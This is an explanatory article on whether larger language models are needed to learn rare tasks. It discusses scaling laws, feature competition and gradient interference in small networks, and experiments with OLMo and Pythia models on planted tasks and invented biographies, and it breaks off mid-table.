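# Is Scaling the Only Way to Make AI Models More Capable? Data, Training Schedules and Architecture as Alternatives to Parameter Count on Rare Tasks

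## What is meant by scale, capability and a rare task?

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. For most of the past decade, developers have made these models more capable by scaling them up, which means using more adjustable values, more training text and more computing power. Larger models often succeed at tasks on which smaller ones do no better than chance, and many of those tasks seldom appear in the training text. Researchers disagree about whether scaling is the only way to make models capable of these tasks. Showing the model more examples, choosing better text, changing when the model sees the text or redesigning the network might each produce some of the same gains.

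### How a model learns from text

A model's parameters, or weights, are the adjustable values in its network, and its size is usually measured by how many it has. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 92 open models ranging from 11 million to 110 billion parameters. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

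The loss measures how wrong those predictions are. For a single token it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. Researchers average the loss over all the tokens in a text, and a lower average means better predictions.

Training repeats one operation, the gradient update, on successive batches of text. The computer calculates the average loss on a batch and works out how a slight change in each parameter would affect that average (the gradient). It then shifts all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In one experiment in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) used batches of 1,024 passages with 4,096 tokens each, or about 4.2 million tokens, and made roughly 50,000 updates. Each update follows the average over its batch,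 so a single unusual example among millions of tokens has little effect on it. All the updates also change the same set of parameters, so a later update can undo the effect of an earlier one.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For a dense model, which uses every parameter on every token, a common estimate is 6 × parameters × tokens. Making a prediction takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, and computing the gradient takes roughly four more. Huang and colleagues' largest model has 4.7 billion parameters, so training it on their full 210 billion tokens would take about 6 × 10^21 operations.

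### The scaling law

Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. Researchers describe the pattern with a fitted formula, a scaling law:

L(N, D) = L0 + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the parameter count and D is the number of training tokens. L0 is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because no person or model can predict every next word. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β by training many models and fitting the curve to the results. Adding data shrinks B/D^β towards zero but does not change A/N^α.

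The exponents are small. Huang and colleagues quote α ≈ 0.46 and β ≈ 0.51 for Chinchilla, a 2022 scaling study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, although the values usually quoted from the study itself are 0.34 and 0.28. Halving the parameter term takes about 4.5 times as many parameters with the higher α and nearly eight times as many with the lower one. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that the familiar graphs of steadily falling loss have logarithmic axes, on which a straight line can represent sharply diminishing returns.

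Liu and colleagues stress that researchers typically fit scaling laws with the architecture and training data held constant, so a better dataset or network design can move the whole curve. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker adds that the laws have held up only for predicting loss on text, and that performance on particular tasks is less regular. By her account, code generation has followed a fairly predictable curve across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have scaled erratically, and many of the fits use fewer than a hundred models.

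### More parameters, more data or more compute

"Scaling" can mean increasing parameters, training tokens or training compute, which are easy to confuse because developers have often increased them together. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, had about ten times the parameters of its predecessor and about ten times the data, according to *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023). If both models made the same number of passes over their data, the rule above implies that GPT-2 used about a hundred times the compute. GPT-2 could write long coherent passages, but it is impossible to tell from comparing the two models which of the increases was responsible.

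The quantities also do not always increase together. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* gives the example of Meta's Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, which both have 70 billion parameters, though the later model took more compute to train because Meta used more tokens. Running costs explain the choice. Until early 2023, developers followed formulas for getting the best result from a given training budget, which meant building larger models as budgets grew. Once millions of people use a model, the cost of answering them can outweigh the cost of training it, and a smaller model trained on more text becomes better value. Developers also use distillation, in which they train a small model to match the performance of a larger one, so part of the small model's ability comes from the larger model's parameters.

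Parameter count is ambiguous for some designs. A mixture-of-experts network contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The active parameters, those that process a given token, can be far fewer than the total. For example, a model might have 100 billion parameters but use only 10 billion for any one token. Its training compute is close to that of a dense model with 10 billion parameters, but it can store what it learns in all 100 billion, so it could be counted as either size. Hooker notes that laws based on training compute did not specify how to count such models, and recommends including all the experts because the final performance depends on all of them.

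### Rare tasks and the long tail

In this literature, a task is a kind of problem with many possible examples, such as adding two numbers or judging which of two quantities is larger. A model has the capability for a task if it correctly answers examples that were not in its training data. This requirement distinguishes learning a task from memorising it. Huang and colleagues built artificial tasks with 10,000 examples each and used half for training and half for testing.

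Training text contains a few tasks that appear very often and many that rarely appear. Word frequencies follow a similar pattern, known as Zipf's law, in which the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often. Suppose a body of text contained 1,000 tasks with frequencies in that proportion. The ten most common would supply 39% of all the examples. The 900 least common would each supply at most about 0.13%, but together they would supply 31%. These rare tasks are called the long tail, and a model that failed on them would fail on a large share of the examples.

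Real training data includes much rarer tasks. For one of the tasks in Huang and colleagues' 2026 experiment, the settings imply that a frequency of 2.4 × 10^-7 means one example in each batch of about 4.2 million tokens. Over the whole run, the model would see about 50,000 examples of four tokens each, including the end-of-document token. That is about one and a half novels' worth of text, scattered through the equivalent of more than a million and a half novels. Such frequencies are hard to measure for natural tasks because the same task appears in many different wordings, so Huang and colleagues invented tasks that ordinary text is unlikely to contain and inserted them at rates they chose.

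Average scores barely reflect performance on tasks this rare. The overall loss is a weighted sum, Σ π_k ℓ_k, where ℓ_k is the loss on task k and π_k is the task's frequency. On a rare task with two possible answers, a model that guesses has a loss of 0.69 on the answer, and a model that has mastered the task has a loss near zero. At a frequency of 2.4 × 10^-7, that difference changes the average loss by about 0.00000017, which is too small for a developer to notice on the loss curve. Benchmark averages have a milder form of the same weakness. Two models can both score 80% even if one makes errors evenly across all topics and the other gets every answer wrong in a fifth of them.

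Hooker argues that because each training update lowers the average loss, common patterns dominate the signal and rare ones contribute little, so a network needs more training time or more capacity to learn them.

### The dispute

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported what they called emergent abilities, and Wei published a list of 137 of them the same year. *Emergent abilities and grokking* describes a pattern in which models do no better than a trivial guess over a long range of training compute, and then performance rises sharply. "Emergent" already had a broader meaning in deep learning, where almost everything a network can do arises in training without anyone designing it. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* distinguishes that meaning from the newer one, which covers only abilities that arise suddenly and unpredictably as models scale. If such abilities exist, nobody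 can predict them from a small model, and a developer who wants one has to build the large model.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo answered in 2023 that the jumps may come from how researchers score the models. *Why Science Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior* summarises the reasoning: scaling laws imply that the error rate per token falls slowly, but an all-or-nothing measure can make this slow improvement look like a leap. *Understanding Emergence in Large Language Models* illustrates this with a problem that takes ten correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the whole chain 11% of the time, and this rises to 35% at 90% per step and 90% at 99% per step, without any sudden change in the model. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* reports Schaeffer's conclusion about artificial general intelligence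 that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

The measurement argument is persuasive about the shape of many curves, and it has changed how researchers evaluate models. On four benchmarks where small models struggled to score above zero, Liu and colleagues replaced plain accuracy with the Brier score, which gives credit for putting more probability on the right answer. But the argument only addresses whether an ability arrives gradually or suddenly. Large models still outperform small ones, and a model that manages each step 80% of the time still fails most ten-step problems. Smooth averages across many benchmarks don't show that individual abilities arrive gradually either, because a sum of many separate jumps at different model sizes would also look smooth. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) uses complexity science to distinguish between systems in which complex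 behaviour arises from simple, uniform parts and systems that receive much of their complexity from their inputs. Language models take in an enormous amount of human writing, which is a reason to look at the data as well as the size of the network.

Hooker, who has worked at Google and led research at the AI company Cohere, argues most forcefully for a different objection, that newer, smaller models keep outperforming these large ones. Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, the average of the best daily scores among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from 38.59% to 77.15% in two years. She attributes the change to better data, training techniques and architectures. She grants that enlarging a model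 is still the least risky way to improve it, which is part of why companies favour it.

Hooker's examples compare models from different years and different developers. They show that an old large model can lose to a new small one, but not how the new recipe would have performed at the larger size. Some of the small models' advantage may also come from scaling up training data, since the Llama 3 generation is Epoch AI's own example of training on more tokens. Hooker has since taken a stronger position, calling the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, "saturated" in a Hindustan Times interview, *Firms need to move to adaptive, energy-efficient AI models* (2026). She now has a commercial interest in the answer, because her company Adaption Labs was founded on the premise that efficient, continuous learning will beat sheer size. The company had raised $50 million, according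 to Observer's *Sara Hooker Raises $50M to Challenge A.I.’s Conventional Wisdom* (2026).

When Liu and colleagues predicted the scores of their 92 models on 12 benchmarks, adding details of architecture and data to parameter and token counts improved the predictions on every benchmark, by a relative 3 to 28%. Design choices therefore help predict scores in ways that size alone does not, though a correlation across published models cannot prove what caused the better scores. Compute still matters a great deal. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain finds that most models trained with fewer than 10^24 operations struggle to beat random guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and that accuracy then rises by about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*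 calls the compute spent on pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns from text, "a primary driver of capabilities", but notes that distillation, synthetic data and later training have weakened the link between that compute and capability.

Hooker writes that when developers radically enlarge a model, the gains fall mostly on rare and underrepresented features of the data, citing studies that she and colleagues published in 2019 and 2020. Small models already handle the common patterns. She objects that this is inefficient, since most of the added capacity goes to learning a very small fraction of the data. Huang and colleagues also find that larger models do better mainly on rare cases, and ask whether adding parameters is the only way to get this advantage. A small model outscoring Falcon 180B on a leaderboard cannot answer that question, because a model's average score can rise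 without it learning the rare cases.

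## Why do small models fail at rare tasks even with more training?

A small model that fails at a rare task may be learning slowly and need more training, or it may be too small to ever learn the task from its mixture of training text. Huang and colleagues argue that some failures are permanent in this way and come from competition between tasks, since the same model could learn the rare task if trained on it alone. They start from scaling laws, work out a mechanism in a network simple enough to analyse exactly, and then look for that mechanism in language models.

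### What scaling laws imply about unlimited data

Under the scaling law, a model with N parameters trained on unlimited data has a predicted loss of L0 + A/N^α. A larger model trained on a finite amount of text, D, has a smaller size term, A/N^α, but also a data term, B/D^β. If its size term is smaller by more than B/D^β, its predicted loss is lower than the smaller model can reach with any amount of data.

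The Chinchilla study, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), supplies numbers for this comparison. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and fitted the formula to their final losses:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For a model with 1 billion parameters and unlimited data, the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.354, or about 2.04. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. The smaller model would never reach that loss, but a model with 10 billion parameters eventually would, because its predicted loss with unlimited data is about 1.85. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones* reports that scaling laws show a small model never reaching a large one's loss, but this is true only when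 the gap in size is wide enough.

The width of the gap depends on the formula's constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed about 240 of the original training runs from a published graph and found that the reported formula fitted them badly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the errors worse. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) includes another fit, based on 217 of the smaller runs. For each set of constants, the table shows the predicted losses and the smallest model that could match Chinchilla with unlimited data.

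| Constants | 1B, unlimited data | 10B, unlimited data | 70B, 1.4T tokens | Smallest model that could match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 2.04 | 1.85 | 1.94 | about 3B |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.17 | 1.98 | 1.97 | about 11B |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 2.26 | 2.06 | 2.02 | about 23B |

The 1-billion-parameter model stays behind Chinchilla in every row. The 10-billion-parameter model overtakes Chinchilla only with the original constants. With the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, it falls short by 0.004, too small a difference to be meaningful.

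Huang and colleagues reach their conclusion by a different route, but some of their numbers are wrong. They write that loss falls as N^-α on unlimited data, with α ≈ 0.46, and as N^-γ under compute-optimal training, which divides a fixed compute budget between parameters and tokens to minimize loss, with γ = 0.34. They conclude that larger models keep an advantage because α is greater than γ. But in the Chinchilla study, 0.46 and the 0.51 they quote for data describe how to divide the compute budget. By one of the study's methods, the best parameter count grows as compute to the power 0.46, and by another, the best token count grows as compute to the power 0.51. The exponent relating loss to size is 0.34, the value they assign to γ.

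The argument requires only a size term that more data cannot reduce and a large enough difference in size, so it works without this inequality. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best division of compute from the loss formula by finding the size at which the loss stops falling. At that point αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, so the loss above L0 is (1 + α/β) × A/N^α, a constant multiple of the A/N^α that would remain with unlimited data. A small model with unlimited data therefore has a higher loss than any compute-optimal model more than (1 + α/β)^(1/α) times its size. That factor is about ten with the published constants, seven with those of Besiroglu and colleagues and five with the 2026 fit. Chinchilla needs a bigger lead under the published constants because, by that fit, it was trained on too little data for its size.

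The claim that the size term persists with unlimited data is an extrapolation, since the Chinchilla runs used between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. When *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) used the formula to predict larger runs from smaller ones, the predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that power laws need not hold indefinitely, and call their argument phenomenological, meaning it describes a pattern without explaining it. The formula also predicts only the average loss, so it cannot be used to tell whether a small model's extra loss is spread over all its text or concentrated in a few tasks.

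### Which features a network keeps

To find out where the shortfall occurs, Huang and colleagues built a network whose best possible solution they could calculate. It receives 1,024 random numbers and performs up to 32 tasks, each of which depends on different combinations of those numbers, called features. Some features strongly affect a task's answer and others affect it only slightly. The network compresses the 1,024 inputs into N numbers, where N is its width, and then uses a separate set of weights for each task to calculate the answer from those N numbers. The network can keep N independent features and loses the rest.

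Leaving out a feature costs more if its task appears often and if the feature matters a lot to that task. Huang and colleagues call the product of the two the feature's utility:

u = π × λ

Here π is the frequency of the task and λ is the importance of the feature, measured as the loss on that task if the network leaves the feature out. The average loss is the sum of the utilities of all the missing features. The network therefore minimizes its average loss by keeping the N features with the highest utility, whichever tasks they belong to.

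Suppose that a common task makes up 95% of the examples and a rare one 5%, and that in both tasks the importance of the jth feature is 1/j². The first feature has an importance of 1, the second 1/4, the third 1/9 and so on. The six features with the highest utility are:

| Rank | Feature | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first feature | 0.95 × 1 = 0.950 |
| 2 | Common task, second feature | 0.95 × 1/4 = 0.238 |
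| 3 | Common task, third feature | 0.95 × 1/9 = 0.106 |
| 4 | Common task, fourth feature | 0.95 × 1/16 = 0.059 |
| 5 | Rare task, first feature | 0.05 × 1 = 0.050 |
| 6 | Common task, fifth feature | 0.95 × 1/25 = 0.038 |

A network of width 4 uses all its capacity on the common task and learns nothing about the rare one. At width 5 it also learns the rare task's first feature, which removes about 61% of that task's loss. The rare task's second feature ranks tenth in utility, at 0.0125, so the network needs a width of 10 to learn it.

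The network of width 4 keeps the common task's fourth feature instead of the rare task's first because the common task appears 19 times as often, so this choice gives the lower average loss. That fourth feature accounts for less than 4% of the common task's loss, but keeping it gives up 61% of the possible improvement on the rare task. Even a network of width 1 could learn the rare task's first feature if it trained only on that task. More training on the same mixture would not help the network of width 4, because it would only bring the network closer to a solution that excludes the rare task. Raising the rare task's share above 1/17 of the examples, or about 5.9%, could help, because its first feature would then rank fourth.

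The rule also applies to complexity, meaning the number of features a task needs in this network. If a task's importance is spread over many features, each has a low utility, and a narrow network may leave most of them out even if the task is fairly common. Huang and colleagues tested this by giving rarer tasks more features of similar importance. Frequency alone no longer predicted what the network would learn, and the network learned some features of a rare task ahead of the less important features of a more common one. Utility still predicted the losses well.

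The simplest test used 32 tasks with one feature each, so that the order of utility was the order of frequency. If the rule is right, a network of width 10 should learn only the ten most common tasks. Huang and colleagues trained networks of 17 widths from 1 to 64, and the results matched the prediction almost exactly. They also tested whether longer training would help, using tasks with several features. They extended training from the standard 100,000 updates to a million at six widths between 8 and 256. The networks still did about as badly as a constant guess on the tasks that had not fitted within their capacity, so in this setting at least, more training did not make up for small size.

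### How updates for common tasks undo rare ones

The ranking rule describes where training ends up, but even a wide network has difficulty getting there on rare tasks, because it sees so few examples of them. In one experiment, the networks had to learn a task that made up 0.25% of the examples, or two or three in an average batch of 1,024. The other examples, about 400 for each rare one, pull the same parameters towards other tasks and can undo what the network has just learned, an effect called gradient interference.

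Huang and colleagues show that the interference depends on how much of the common tasks the network has yet to learn. They call the remaining loss on those tasks the residual, δ, and prove that the tasks' combined gradient is at most 2√(λ₁δ), where λ₁ is the highest utility of any common feature. Cutting the residual to a quarter of its value halves this bound. A wide network can learn nearly everything useful about the common tasks, after which examples of them barely change its parameters. A narrow network has no room for the remaining features, so its residual always stays large.

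In the example above, suppose a few rare examples push the network of width 4 towards the rare task's first feature, which has a utility of 0.050. To make room, the network has to give up some of the common task's fourth feature, which has a utility of 0.059. This raises the average loss, so the next common examples push the network back. At width 5, the weakest common feature the network could hold has a utility of only 0.038. Replacing it with the rare feature lowers the average loss, so the change lasts.

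An even smaller model shows how quickly forgetting happens. Its one neuron can point towards a common task, a rare task or somewhere in between. A rare example turns it slightly towards the rare task. Each common example then multiplies that small angle by about 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. After G common examples, about e^(−2ηG) of the turn remains. With a learning rate of 0.01, that is about 82% after ten common examples and 13% after a hundred. Because the turn shrinks exponentially, a neuron that sees the rare task seldom enough starts almost from scratch each time. In a simulation where one task made up 90% of the examples and the other 10%, a single neuron settled on the common task. With two neurons, each specialised in a different task, and the model kept its ability on the rare one.

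Rarity and forgetting are hard to separate, because a rarer task has both fewer examples and longer gaps between them. Huang and colleagues separated them by keeping the total number of rare examples constant and changing only the gaps. They held back the rare task's examples for 64 to 1,280 updates, then put them all into a single batch. The task made up about 0.06% of the data, so a batch of 512 examples contained about 20 rare ones when the gap was 64 updates and about 390 when it was 1,280.

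Longer gaps between bursts of rare-task examples reduced learning at every width, but the decline was far steeper in narrow networks. A narrow network represented the rare task briefly after each burst, but that representation faded almost to zero before the next one. A wide network kept part of what it had gained and added to it with the next burst. Performance on the frequent tasks hardly changed.

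Forgetting probably explains only part of the effect of longer gaps. Longer gaps also pack the same examples into fewer updates, and training capped the gradient in each update, so a burst of 390 examples could not move the network twenty times as far as a burst of 20. This cap may cause some of the decline. But networks of every width received the same bursts, and the recordings show the narrow ones losing the rare task between bursts, which is direct evidence of forgetting.

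### Planting rare tasks in a language model's training data

The simplified network lacks much of what makes language models useful, including features shared between tasks. A model trained on ordinary text that has learned to compare lengths may already have most of what it needs to compare weights, and a rare task that reuses common features would need little extra capacity. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the work with OLMo, a family of language models developed by the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their code and training data.

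The experiments used models of five sizes, labelled 4M, 20M, 300M, 1B and 4B, trained on up to 210 billion tokens. The models differ mainly in width, which runs from 64 in the smallest to 4,096 in the largest. All have 16 layers except the smallest, which has eight.

To build the two planted tasks, the researchers chose 100 tokens at random and gave each a value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model sees two of these tokens and has to predict a third that indicates whether the first has the lower value. For example, in "address analyze pony", "pony" means true. In the modular addition task, the answer is the token whose value equals the sum of the other two, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. The model never sees the values, so it has to work out the order of the tokens, or the arithmetic, from the examples.

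The frequencies ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Huang and colleagues also give the range as 7.8 × 10^-3 to 2.4 × 10^-8, without stating a unit. The lower figure must be in examples per training token, since a batch in the comparison experiment contains about 4.2 million tokens. The upper figure cannot be in the same unit, because it would put thousands of examples into a batch with room for only 1,024, one at the start of each passage. A thousand examples per batch is about 2.4 × 10^-4 per token, so the per-batch range is safer to use.

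The larger models learned both tasks at lower frequencies than the smaller ones did, and they answered both training examples and new ones correctly. Huang and colleagues present test accuracy as colours on a grid, without numbers, which shows the direction of the result more clearly than its size. On modular addition, only the larger models showed grokking, and only at the higher frequencies. In grokking, a model first memorises its training examples and much later begins to answer new ones correctly.

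The researchers also checked that the models had found the underlying rule. Models that had learned the comparison task represented the order of the tokens along a single direction in their internal activity. When the researchers replaced one token's position along that direction with another's, the model's answer changed accordingly in 96% of cases. This order was easier to find in larger models and in models that had seen more examples.

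When a batch contained between 10 and 100 comparison examples, models with the same loss on general text had about the same loss on the planted task, whatever their size. Larger models reached a given loss sooner. At one example per batch, the smaller models followed this pattern at first, then levelled off one after another, each at a different loss, while the larger ones continued to improve. Larger models also reached a lower loss on the rare task for the same training compute.

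Levelling off is weaker evidence than the million-update test in the simplified network, because the OLMo runs lasted about 50,000 updates and grokking shows that a model can improve suddenly after a long period without progress. Still, the small models were trained well past the point at which a developer would normally call them undertrained. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on about 20 tokens per parameter. A full OLMo run of 210 billion tokens came to about 570 tokens per parameter for the 300M model (which has 371 million parameters) and more than 7,000 for the 20M model.

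The experiment on gaps gave a similar result to the one in the simplified network. The researchers inserted one comparison example in every batch, ten in every tenth batch, and so on up to 100 in every hundredth, so every model saw the same number of examples. Short gaps made almost no difference, but long ones left the models with a higher loss on the task. When the examples came in bursts of 100, the larger models retained more of the improvement from each burst.

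Huang and colleagues then used gradients to compare the direction of each actual parameter update with the direction that would improve performance on the comparison task. They measured the cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, for the first-layer neurons that mattered most to the task.

| Model | Whole update, when the batch contained the task | Part of the update from ordinary text |
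|---|---|---|
| 20M | Swung widely from batch to batch | 0.10 ± 0.09 |
| 300M | 0.04 ± 0.04 | Close to zero |
| 1B | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.00008 ± 0.02 |

In the 1B model, ordinary text had almost no consistent effect along the direction that the task needed, so the task's own signal stood out. In the 20M model, ordinary text moved the parameters back and forth along that direction by as much as the task did, which Huang and colleagues interpret as interference. But ordinary text's average effect was positive (0.10), so on balance it pushed the 20M model slightly towards the task, and the damage would have to come from the large swings around that average. These measurements cover one task and one layer, and they are consistent with the account of forgetting but don't prove it. The evidence from the gaps is more convincing because the researchers changed the cause directly and observed the effect.

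Huang and colleagues say that their results are not a complete theory of scaling. Both planted tasks are artificial, with three tokens per example. Their frequencies match those of tasks that OLMo models learn in ordinary training, so much rarer tasks might behave differently. The researchers did not test models larger than 4B parameters or models deliberately trained far beyond the compute-optimal amount. They also say that size is not the only way to learn a rare task. They suggest that raising the task's frequency might be more efficient, and point to existing methods that reduce interference by removing the part of one task's gradient that conflicts with another's.

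### Other explanations of why size helps

The simplest alternative is that larger models are more sample-efficient, meaning they learn more from each example. A smaller model could then reach the same ability with enough extra training. Du, Zeng and colleagues provide good evidence for this view in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained more than 30 models with the same architecture on the same text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss got the same scores, whether they had 1.5 billion parameters or 32 billion. On four of the benchmarks, including MMLU's exam questions and GSM8K's maths problems, models of every size scored no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

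These findings agree with the OLMo results for tasks that appeared 10 to 100 times per batch. The two differ on rarer tasks, where models with the same general loss had different abilities. Du and colleagues' benchmarks average over many questions of familiar kinds, so they would be unlikely to reveal such a difference. Du and colleagues also note that when the training text contains nothing similar to a question, performance on it may depend on factors other than loss, such as model size.

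Small models may also fail because they lack expressivity, meaning they cannot represent the required function whatever data they see. Huang and colleagues ruled this out in their simplified network by using only tasks that networks of every width could learn separately. On the comparison task in OLMo, small and large models followed the same path at higher frequencies, which suggests that the small models could represent the answer. The evidence on modular addition is less clear, because only the larger models learned the general rule, even when examples were plentiful.

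Small language models have a well-studied limit on what they can represent, called the softmax bottleneck. A model's last layer converts an internal list of numbers, whose length is the model's width, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because the vocabulary is usually much larger than the width, a narrow model cannot produce every possible pattern of scores. *Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) found that models with a width under about 1,000 can get worse late in training and then stop improving, and traced this to the bottleneck. The 4M and 20M OLMo models have widths of 64 and 192, while the 300M model has a width of 1,024, so the bottleneck might explain some of the difference between them. But the bottleneck is present at every task frequency, so it does not easily explain why the small models fell behind only when the comparison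 task was rare.

The last layer may also restrict what a small model can learn. During training, the error signal passes back through this layer and is reduced from one value per vocabulary token to one per unit of width. Godey and Artzi report in *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) that 95 to 99% of the signal's magnitude is lost in this step. They also constructed a very simple artificial language that the model could represent perfectly but that became increasingly hard to learn because of this loss. *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (2026) adds that the missing part still trains the last layer, so the model as a whole uses it. Like gradient interference, this would be a failure to learn in a model with enough capacity to represent the answer.

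Researchers at MIT propose a different account in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025). In the network Huang and colleagues analysed, the best solution either keeps a feature or leaves it out. A network in superposition instead stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, so each one slightly disturbs the others. If the features point in roughly random directions, the average squared overlap between two of them is 1/m in a network of width m. The MIT team argue that the loss from this disturbance also falls as 1/m, so doubling the width halves it. In real open models they measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes about 47% of that part of the loss.

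The MIT team's model resembles the ranking rule when superposition is weak. Features then barely overlap, and a narrow network has to leave out the less frequent ones. The loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do too. When superposition is strong, the loss falls in much the same way for many different patterns of frequency, and the team believe that real language models are in this state. In its simplest form, strong superposition would make a narrow model a little worse at everything. However, the small OLMo models matched larger ones on general text but stopped improving on the rare task, which looks more like frequent features crowding out rare ones.

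The MIT measurements cannot settle the question either, because they come from the last layer of each model and treat each token as a feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that the measurements do not identify what causes the loss to fall with size in the rest of the network. It recommends testing whether the amount of overlap predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the model's width or the features' frequencies.

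Some evidence runs against the idea that larger models retain more. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of how models can keep learning after their initial training, reports that among models of 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, the larger ones forgot more when researchers fine-tuned them on one new task after another. Huang and colleagues cite experiments on vision models by Ramasesh and colleagues that support their own account. Successive fine-tuning differs from pretraining on a mixture because the old tasks stop appearing, whereas a rare task in a mixture eventually comes back and the model can build on whatever it has kept.

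A model may also retain examples without gaining a general ability. Huang and colleagues regard memorisation as a step towards learning a rule, since a model has to retain scattered examples long enough to find what they have in common. In *Latent Taxonomies*, however, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) found that larger models could memorise faster and generalise less. They invented eight entities, arranged them in a hidden family tree and added facts about them to the training text of models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They then tested whether a model that had learned a new fact about one entity would rate that fact as more likely to be true of a close relative than of a distant one. This tendency was weaker in larger models trained on the same data. The researchers suggest that a large model can store each fact separately, while a small one has to save space by using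 the tree's categories.

The invented facts made up about 2 to 4% of the training tokens, and the models saw them for only 5,000 updates. That share is tens of thousands of times that of the comparison task at one example per batch. Even small models easily retain facts that appear so often, so the advantage that Huang and colleagues attribute to size would hardly matter. Sobotka and colleagues also tested the model's guess about a fact it had never seen, for which the training text supplied no answer, whereas each planted OLMo task had a definite rule. Both groups found that larger models retain individual examples better. Whether a model then learns a general rule from those examples seems to depend on how much the rule would still reduce its loss once it has memorised them.

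## Can showing a task more often replace a larger model?

In the two-task example, a network of width 4 learned nothing about the rare task when that task made up 5% of the examples. If its share rises to 8%, the utility of its first feature rises from 0.050 to 0.080, while that of the common task's fourth feature falls to 0.92 × 1/16, or 0.0575. The rare task's first feature now ranks fourth, so the network learns it.

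When the network of width 4 learns the rare task's first feature, it no longer learns the common task's fourth. The loss on the rare task falls from 1.64 to 0.64, while the remaining loss on the common task rises from about 0.22 to 0.28. For the network to learn the rare task's second feature as well, the rare task would have to make up more than 4/13 of the examples, or about 31%, and the network would then lose the common task's third feature too. A network of width 10 learns the same two rare features when the rare task makes up 5% of the examples, and it still has room for eight common ones.

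### Sudden jumps in recall

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, tested whether showing a language model facts more often can replace making it larger. They invented people and gave each one a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. Each time a biography appeared in training, they shuffled its five sentences and picked the wording at random from a set of templates. They mixed the biographies with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using the design of Pythia, a family of open research models. To test recall, they gave a model the start of a sentence about a person and accepted only an exact match for the missing fact.

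The mixing ratio is the share of training tokens that comes from the biographies. With 320,000 biographies and a fixed ratio, recall stayed near zero as the models got larger, then jumped above 60% once they passed a certain size. That size was smaller at higher ratios. Raising the ratio for a 70M model had a similar effect, averaged over three runs of 32 billion tokens each. Random guessing would score about 0.4%.

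| Mixing ratio | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 27.5% |
| 0.40 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | 58.1% |

The change was even more abrupt for a 410M model given 1.28 million biographies, which learned almost none of them at a ratio of 0.3 and 80% at 0.4. The 2.8B and 6.9B models also had thresholds, but Gu and colleagues only had enough compute to train each on one or two billion tokens, far too few to show what a fully trained model of that size would do.

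These ratios are very high by normal standards. Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of the tokens in the training data of OLMo 2, a later version of the models that Huang and colleagues used. But each ratio covers the biographies of all 320,000 people, so at a ratio of 0.3, each biography makes up about one millionth of the training data.

More training did not help below the threshold. At a ratio of 0.2, Gu and colleagues trained the 70M model on 512 billion tokens, so that each biography appeared about 3,000 times, and recall was still near zero. The 410M model also failed at this ratio, though it had seen each biography only about 200 times. Another set of runs separates the share from the number of exposures. The researchers trained the 70M model for longer at lower ratios, so that it saw each biography about 400 times in every run:

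| Mixing ratio | Training tokens | Exposures per biography | Facts recalled |
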